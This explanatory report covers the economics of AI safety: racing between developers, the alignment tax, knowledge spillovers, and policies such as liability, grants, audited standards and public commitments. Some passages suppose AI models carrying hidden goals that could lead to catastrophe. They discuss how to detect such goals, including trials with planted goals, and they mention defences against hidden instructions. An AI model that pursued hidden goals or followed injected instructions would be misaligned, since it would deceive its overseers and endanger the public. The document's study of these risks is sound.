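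*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing between developers affects the risk of catastrophe. Three racing developers would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Under a common limit chosen to give them the best joint result, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one developer slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost.

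These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model is therefore not evidence that developers race this hard. But it implies that if they do, they are driven mostly by the wish to beat rivals, because impatience and indifference to other firms' losses are too weak to explain it.

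### When safety and performance conflict

All these models assume that safety takes something away from speed. How much it takes may change as AI improves. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this by asking whether cheaper computing power makes a race safer. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety:

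**p = B × X_p^β**

**s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)**

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. *X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of computing power used for each. *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly adding more improves the result. The important term is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. It represents the part of the alignment tax that grows with capability.

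Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads a developer with *s* = 9 to double its spending on both safety and performance. If θ = 2, *s* falls to about 6.4, because the added difficulty of controlling the system outweighs the extra safety work. If θ = 0.5, *s* rises to about 10.7.

When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues tested this condition by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, but they did not prove it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that extra resources can help or harm. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors, firms may use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer.

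The trade-off nearly disappears when θ is close to zero, and it reverses when θ is negative. Jensen and colleagues suggest this could happen if buyers consider only safe systems good. Few people would buy a driverless car that was fast and comfortable but often crashed, so its manufacturer can't improve the car much without making it safer. Similarly, feedback training made models more useful at little cost.

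Even for driverless cars, the trade-off can return when a company gives the system a harder job. Jensen and colleagues point out that a car allowed on city streets is more useful than one restricted to motorways, but harder to make equally safe. The same is probably true of an AI agent that can send emails without asking permission. So a low alignment tax on a chatbot doesn't guarantee a low one on an agent.

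The value of θ also affects whether close competition is dangerous. When θ is high, evenly matched developers cut corners on safety to get ahead, while a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. When θ is low, evenly matched developers can both keep their systems safe, but a widening gap may do harm because the weaker developer cuts corners to catch up.

### When buyers reward a virtue they can see

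Evidence from the car industry suggests that competition can improve products in ways that mostly benefit people other than the buyer. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) combined data on patents by 7,060 firms in the industry across 25 countries, how much people in each firm's markets were willing to pay to protect the environment, and how strong competition was.

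In one study, firms whose customers cared more about the environment produced more clean inventions, and the effect was larger where competition was stronger. Plausible increases in both environmental concern and competition could stimulate clean invention as much as a large rise in fuel prices, according to the study. The proposed explanation is that firms develop greener products to avoid competing only on price.

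Competition strengthens this motive by reducing what firms earn from their existing products. Suppose two firms sell nearly identical cars, and either could earn $100 million a year with a greener model. The greener model would add the full $100 million if a price war had reduced their current profits to zero, but only $60 million if they avoided undercutting each other and already earned $40 million each. It would add nothing if customers didn't value cleaner cars.

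The result suggests that customers will sometimes pay to protect other people as well as themselves. Exhaust mostly harms people outside the car, yet buyers' concern about it apparently affected what firms invented. In the adoption inequality, that concern became part of *s*, the sales a firm gains or keeps. Some people seem to have chosen Claude for similar reasons after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

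But those customers were responding to a public refusal, which is much easier to see than the quality of a safeguard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that market forces can produce the right amount of product safety if buyers know how much harm to expect from each product. They think buyers of complex AI systems probably won't know this, just as airline passengers can't evaluate aviation software.

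Competition rewards companies for what customers believe about their products, so an AI developer can win a reputation for safety without doing the safety work. Volkswagen, for example, advertised its diesel cars as clean until American regulators announced in 2015 that software in the cars cheated on emissions tests.

The study is also a limited guide to AI because it counts patents, which show that firms invented cleaner technology but not whether they stopped selling dirty cars. If AI is similar, competition for concerned customers might lead developers to invent better safeguards while still selling systems without them.

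### Why developers share safety research but do too little

Knowledge spillovers discourage a developer from paying for research that its rivals can copy. Companies can still publish a good deal of safety research, as they do, because deciding whether to do research is different from deciding whether to publish it.

In the earlier example, a method costs 20 to discover and saves each of five developers 8. Suppose the discoverer would also gain 3 if its rivals used the method, perhaps because an accident at any company would bring bad publicity for all of them. A developer that already had the method would gain by publishing it. But a developer deciding whether to look for the method would expect a total benefit of only 11, so it would not pay 20 to discover it. If all five shared the cost, each would pay 4 and save at least 8.

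Askell and colleagues recommend that developers collaborate on research and engineering problems. They say competitors are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share large gains from cooperating, share large losses if everyone defects, have little to lose if others don't reciprocate, and have little to gain from cheating. Joint research on safeguards meets the last two conditions better than a joint slowdown does. A developer that contributes to a failed project loses only what it contributed, while one that slows down alone may lose its place in the market.

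Developers have less reason to share safety research that, like feedback training, also gives rivals a better product.

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability research, they would all slow to a common limit. None could get ahead by working faster, and each would bear the full risk its research added, because every developer would immediately have any advance. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases fall well short of this. They come late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

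### When only careful developers adopt a technique

Some people concerned about AI risk argue that safety research can backfire as long as developers are free to ignore it. Adopting each new technique slows careful developers down, so reckless ones who skip it pull ahead. Their lead tends to grow because it attracts investment and gives them better AI to use in further research. The most advanced developer might then be more reckless than the leader would have been if nobody had invented the techniques.

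A small difference in growth rates could compound into a large gap in research capacity. If a reckless developer's capacity doubles every year and a careful one's grows by 90 per cent from the same starting point, the careful one will be 23 per cent behind after five years. If safety work reduces the careful developer's growth to 75 per cent, it will have about half its rival's capacity by then.

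However, the argument applies only to some techniques. Suppose two developers would each gain 6 in sales and avoided penalties by adopting a technique. The careful one also values preventing harm at 5, and the reckless one values it at 0. If the technique costs 10, only the careful developer adopts it, and it loses 4 in money compared with its rival. Both would adopt the technique if it cost 5, and neither would if it cost 12. Only techniques that cost between 6 and 11 put the careful developer at a disadvantage.

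Research that makes an existing technique cheaper can therefore have the opposite of the predicted effect. If the cost falls from 10 to 5, the reckless developer will adopt the technique too, and the careful one will no longer fall behind. The argument is stronger for research that finds new problems, because each problem adds another expensive precaution for a careful developer to take.

Jensen and colleagues find a related danger in helping careful developers. If one developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, giving it cheaper computing often makes the race more dangerous overall, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Helping the careful developer is better than helping its rival when only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful developer is much more worried about safety.

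So far, careful developers have not clearly fallen behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and all three are leading AI developers. This doesn't prove that safety helped them, because rich companies can afford larger safety teams and attract more scrutiny. But if safety techniques had greatly slowed the companies that used them, the companies with failing grades would probably be further ahead.

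### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

The race models depend heavily on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues warn that this advantage may be small, since later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Anthropic released Claude after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and still became a leading developer, so being first with a popular chatbot was not decisive. A lead could matter more if AI begins to improve very rapidly, because the gap between companies might then keep growing.

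Investors give developers another reason to hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Developers will need to earn that money back, partly by keeping customers from moving to cheaper open models. Unlike a race with one winner, this pressure to stay competitive continues year after year. It is also less uniformly bad for safety, because customers can leave after a visible safety failure.

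Leaders of AI developers say they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the chief executives of all the main developers want to "disarm" but fear that investors would remove them if they acted alone, Fortune (2026) reports. These statements fit the version of the example in which both racing and restraint are stable, but they are also easy to make while nobody expects a general pause.

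A company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry without being especially public-spirited. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that common limits would relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, which may reflect that pressure, or they may never have meant the pledges.

Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model should provide better evidence. If its rivals also slow down, and not because of an accident or a new law of their own, one developer's restraint may be able to spread. If they use the time to get ahead, Gan's prediction that one developer can achieve little alone will look more accurate.

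## Which policies suit which driver?

A developer that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors, but a government or a large funder can change every developer's incentives at once. Some policies create demand, which raises *s* or *e* in the adoption inequality. Research funding mostly lowers *c*, and a few policies protect *m* by helping committed people keep their influence.

### Why one policy is rarely enough

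*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) explains that markets undersupply green technology because of both externalities and knowledge spillovers. An AI safety technique that protects outsiders and is easy to copy has both problems.

A charge on pollution makes a cleaner method more valuable, but an inventor who expects to keep only half of that value will still do too little research. A research subsidy can make up for the half the inventor loses, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use the resulting method.

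Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, estimated what it costs to rely on a single policy. They modelled American electricity generation over five years and then a further twenty, with research in the first period making renewable power cheaper in the second. They set each of six policies just high enough to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4.8 per cent:

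| Policy used alone | Cost compared with a carbon price |
|---|---|
| Carbon price of $7 a ton | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.61 |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 12.49 |

The research subsidy is so expensive because it alone has to make renewable power cheap enough to displace fossil fuels. It achieves almost nothing in the first five years, and the government has to pay 88 per cent of research costs.

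The cheapest approach combines policies. If the government pays half the cost of research and adds a small subsidy for early production, the carbon price needed for the same cut in emissions falls from $7 to $4.50. In this model, a carbon price alone costs the economy $240 million a year, while the combination produces a gain of about $40 million. The carbon price still accounts for most of the reduction, since the research subsidy would cut emissions by only 1.4 per cent without it.

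The figure of 12.49 depends heavily on assumptions, and ranged from about 3.5 to 44 when Fischer and Newell varied them. They studied modest improvements to technology that already worked, and expect research support to matter more for breakthroughs. Some AI safety problems have no working solution yet, so research funding may compare much better with other policies there, though developers could still ignore the results.

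Policy support may only need to be temporary. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models how a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can overcome the path dependence that keeps researchers improving dirty technology. In the model, if clean technology can easily replace dirty technology, both policies can eventually end because researchers will prefer clean technology without them.

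In one of their simulations, a government that used only a carbon tax had to set the initial tax 40 times higher than a government that also subsidised research. In another, delaying policy by ten years was as costly as losing 8.5 per cent of consumption in every period. For AI, this suggests that a safe training method may need only temporary policy support if it produces equally useful models, while a technique with a lasting alignment tax would need lasting support.

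### Policies that create demand

A **performance standard** sets a required result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. Outside auditors then check the results. Inventors of pollution scrubbers improved whatever the rules rewarded, so an AI standard needs a test that closely tracks the harm it is meant to prevent. Auditors also need test questions the developer hasn't seen and access to the models it uses internally.

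If a government keeps its whole standard secret, an independent company can't design a safeguard to meet it, and outsiders can't judge whether the standard is any good. The White House, for example, decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A government could avoid these problems by publishing the method and the pass mark but not the questions. It also shouldn't require a particular technique, because Jaffe and colleagues warn that official support can entrench one technology and discourage a better one.

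**Liability** makes developers pay for harm they cause. If they buy insurance, the insurer has a reason to charge careless developers more or to refuse cover until they add a safeguard. For this to work, courts must be able to trace the harm to the developer, and insurers need enough past claims to estimate the risk. Both are feasible for data leaks, but catastrophes have no claims history.

Liability is also a weaker incentive when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It would reject a safeguard that cost $300 million a year, even if the safeguard eliminated the danger. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, because no insurer could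 pay the other $9 trillion. Liability can also drive away suppliers, as it did with medical implants.

**Government purchasing** can create demand without a new law. Jaffe and colleagues point out that governments own so many buildings and vehicles that their purchases affect how fast a technology spreads. A tax office, like a business, could write a test for hidden instructions into its contracts, but only if its officials want the safeguard. The Pentagon instead used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude.

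**Prizes and advance market commitments** promise a reward for something that doesn't exist yet. A prize pays for the invention, whereas a commitment usually pays only when someone uses the invention, so it also encourages adoption. AI safety doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, though a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* wrote that a group was thinking about one.

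The sponsor would have to define success before anyone had achieved it. For example, it could promise to subsidise a tool that detects hidden goals in AI models. Judges would train 100 models, give 50 of them a hidden goal, and require the tool to identify at least 45 of those while wrongly flagging no more than two of the others. The main risk is that planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, so the sponsor could end up paying for a tool that passed the trial but missed the accidental ones.

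### Policies that make safety easier to build

**Grants** pay for research that companies would not fund, and they can start before a government is ready to regulate. Jaffe and colleagues note that a government could instead encourage research by announcing strict rules for the distant future, but that inventors may not believe the announcement.

Britain's Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with £15 million and received more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Governments, charities and AI companies later raised the total to £27 million, which paid for 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each. One project, at the non-profit LawZero, is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design, an area that companies have mostly neglected. OpenAI, one of the funders, argues that independent teams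 can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

The Alignment Project pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Meeting a milestone can show that a team ran its experiments, but not that AI became safer. A programme can be worthwhile even if some of its projects fail. Jaffe and colleagues describe a review of two decades of American energy research in which a handful of very valuable programmes justified the cost of all the rest. The successful programmes tended to involve many companies, which helped keep the research commercially useful.

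Grants can be unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer, but now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely (*The Alignment Project*). A university can't easily hire people for a five-year project when funding is this uncertain. Rapid increases in funding can also push up salaries instead of producing more research, because it takes years to train new researchers. Jaffe and colleagues recommend paying for training as well.

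**Access to computing power** helps researchers who have good ideas but can't afford to test them on large models. The Alignment Project offers some. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a financial market for computing power and better access for researchers, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. It is easy to measure how much computing power a project receives but much harder to tell whether it is improving safety or capability. A badly targeted programme could speed up development of the systems it was meant to make safer.

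A **tax credit** lets companies choose the research, which helps when they know more than officials about what will work. The government has to define safety research, and companies have a reason to relabel other work to fit the definition. The credit also pays for research companies would have done anyway. If a 20 per cent credit leads a company to raise its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research.

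**Public laboratories** can do research that no company would profit from, and can test companies' models without a product of their own to protect. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. Its work depends on that access and on political support. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Collin Burns, the new head of the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was forced out within days of starting.

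A laboratory's advice may not be enough to change what companies do. The American government has long paid university engineers to visit smaller companies and recommend ways to save energy. Companies adopted only about half of the recommended projects, although the engineers expected them to be worthwhile (Jaffe et al.). AI developers have even less reason to follow advice that would mainly benefit other people.

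### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

A government could also require developers to use more of their computing power for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether developers should take that computing power from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable.

The model covers one developer over the same 18 months as Gan's model of racing developers. By the end, AI surpasses the best human experts. At first, 50 per cent of the developer's computing power goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The developer must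 also reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes it.

Both uses have diminishing returns. If capability research keeps its share, *i* is the customers' share and *s* here is the safety share, both in per cent, then

**loss to customers = 1 − √(i / 45)**

**speed of safety progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5)**

Cutting the customers' share to 35.2 per cent uses up the permitted loss of 11.5 per cent and raises the safety share to 14.8 per cent. Safety research then has nearly three times as much computing power, but safety knowledge grows only about 36 per cent faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

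The developer can reduce it to 51 per cent, with the same total loss to customers, by doing more of the safety work early. The developer starts by using more than a third of its computing power for safety research and returns to 5 per cent halfway to the final level of capability. Early knowledge reduces the danger from every later model. Customers also lose less from early cuts, because the models are weaker and there is less computing power to take away.

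Taking computing power from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them but also prolongs the danger from each existing model. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, and taking a given share from research reduces the danger 25 per cent more than taking the same share from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need at the end.

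The better source for the extra safety work depends on how much of that computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, their share would rise to 95 per cent, so delay would do a lot of harm and the work should draw only on their share. If they could use no more than 45 per cent, research should contribute too. The break-even point is 63.5 per cent. In either case, also cutting research improves the best result by less than one percentage point.

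Research should also contribute if it already uses more than about 64 per cent of the computing power. That may be the case at Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, although this includes free users and internal use. A regulator willing to impose much larger losses on customers should also cut research's share, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more than the last.

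The 75 per cent again comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example and is not an estimate of the real risk. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, early safety work lowers it to 14 per cent, and taking computing power from capability research still reduces the risk more than taking it from customers. The estimate of how much safety research helps is also a judgment, based on a guess that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, taking the computing power from customers would reduce the risk more.

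The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months and that the regulator can see what the developer's computers are doing. Gan acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and that some work advances both. A developer could therefore meet a required safety share by relabeling work it already does as safety research.

### Policies that protect commitment

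A **company charter** can give people with no financial stake the power to overrule managers. Outsiders need to know who can stop a release and who can remove the people with that power. Anthropic's trust has only weak protection against removal, because the founders can dissolve it with shareholders' support.

**Whistleblower protection** makes it less risky for employees to act on their concerns. It works best when the law or the company's own policy requires something specific. An engineer can prove that a company skipped a four-week test, but would struggle to prove that it wasn't careful enough. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report severe risks. But legal protection can't replace millions of dollars in shares, and employees can report only dangers they have noticed.

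**Public commitments** let outsiders criticise a company that breaks its word. A promise to spend a fixed share of computing power or money on safety is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously, but only if the company publishes the figures. OpenAI's promise to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on safety failed partly because it didn't publish them. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. A target that large would give companies a strong incentive to define safety broadly.

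**Philanthropy** can support work that neither customers nor governments want. In its call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy preferred work on models that misbehave without being provoked over work on stopping deliberate attacks. This is sensible because businesses already pay for security. The foundation Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to develop better ways to measure and predict misaligned behaviour, which could eventually give regulators something to test. But donors can't make companies adopt what they fund, and a field with few donors is vulnerable if one loses interest.

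### Two cases

The same policy can succeed with one technique and fail with another. Suppose a defence against hidden instructions costs a developer $100 million a year, mostly in extra computing. It would bring in $60 million in sales, avoid $10 million in damages, and prevent other harm, which the developer considers worth $10 million to prevent. These benefits total $80 million, less than the cost, so the developer doesn't adopt the defence.

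The second technique, which nobody has invented yet, would check whether a model has a hidden goal that could lead it to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe is the one in the liability example, with an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Using the check would cost $300 million a year. The developer would value it at $50 million a year, and customers would pay nothing extra for it.

The developer has no reason to fund this research, because using even a successful result would cost the company more than it would gain. Suppose a public funder pays for eight independent projects at $20 million each, and each has a 1 in 4 chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent.

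The table shows what happens under different policies, in millions of dollars a year. The rows for hidden goals assume that the grants have already produced a working check.

| Technique and policy | *s* | *e* | *m* | *c* | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden instructions** | | | | | |
| No policy | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 | No |
| Government purchasing | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| Stronger liability | 60 | 40 | 10 | 100 | Yes |
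| Research grants | 60 | 10 | 10 | 90 | No |
| **Hidden goals** | | | | | |
| Grants alone | 0 | 0 | 50 | 300 | No |
| Grants and government purchasing | 30 | 0 | 50 | 300 | No |
| Grants and liability | 0 | 100 | 50 | 300 | No |
| Grants and an audited standard | 0 | 300 | 50 | 300 | Yes |
| Grants, then more research to cut costs | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Yes |

Purchasing and liability work against hidden instructions because the defence already exists, buyers can test it, and victims can trace a leak. Grants achieve less there because a new discovery may not make the defence much cheaper to run on every request. The developer's engineers are also better placed to reduce that cost, and would have a reason to try once customers demanded the defence.

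With hidden goals, neither purchasing nor liability would have produced the check, and both are too weak to get the developer to use it. The audited standard works here because the developer faces a 50 per cent chance of a $600 million fine, 3 per cent of its $20 billion yearly sales. Imposing that standard before the research succeeded would have been a mistake, because auditors would have had nothing reliable to check and the developer could have complied through paperwork alone. The option in the last row needs no regulation, but it depends on researchers reducing the cost by more than 85 per cent and on the developer continuing to care.

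| Driver | Policy | What someone has to measure | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Performance standard with outside audits | Safety on tests the developer hasn't seen | Developers improve the score without reducing the harm |
| Demand | Liability with insurance | Who caused the harm, and how likely it was | The damage exceeds what the developer can pay |
| Demand | Government purchasing | Performance on a test in the contract | Officials don't want the safeguard |
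| Demand | Prizes and advance market commitments | Whether an invention meets a standard set in advance | The standard rewards the wrong invention |
| Technical opportunity | Grants | Research results, including failures, over many years | Funding stops, or nobody uses the results |
| Technical opportunity | Computing access or a required safety share | What the computing power is used for | It speeds up capability research |
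| Technical opportunity | Tax credits | Extra spending on safety research | Companies relabel work or claim for what they would have done anyway |
| Technical opportunity | Public laboratories | Models' behaviour, with full access to them | Companies or politicians withdraw support |
| Mission commitment | Company charters | Who can stop a release | The people in control change the rules |
| Mission commitment | Whistleblower protection | Whether the company broke a specific promise | Staff have too much to lose or don't know about the danger |
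| Mission commitment | Public commitments | Spending, computing power or completed tests | The company weakens the promise |
| Mission commitment | Philanthropy | Progress on problems that others neglect | Developers ignore the results, or a major donor leaves |
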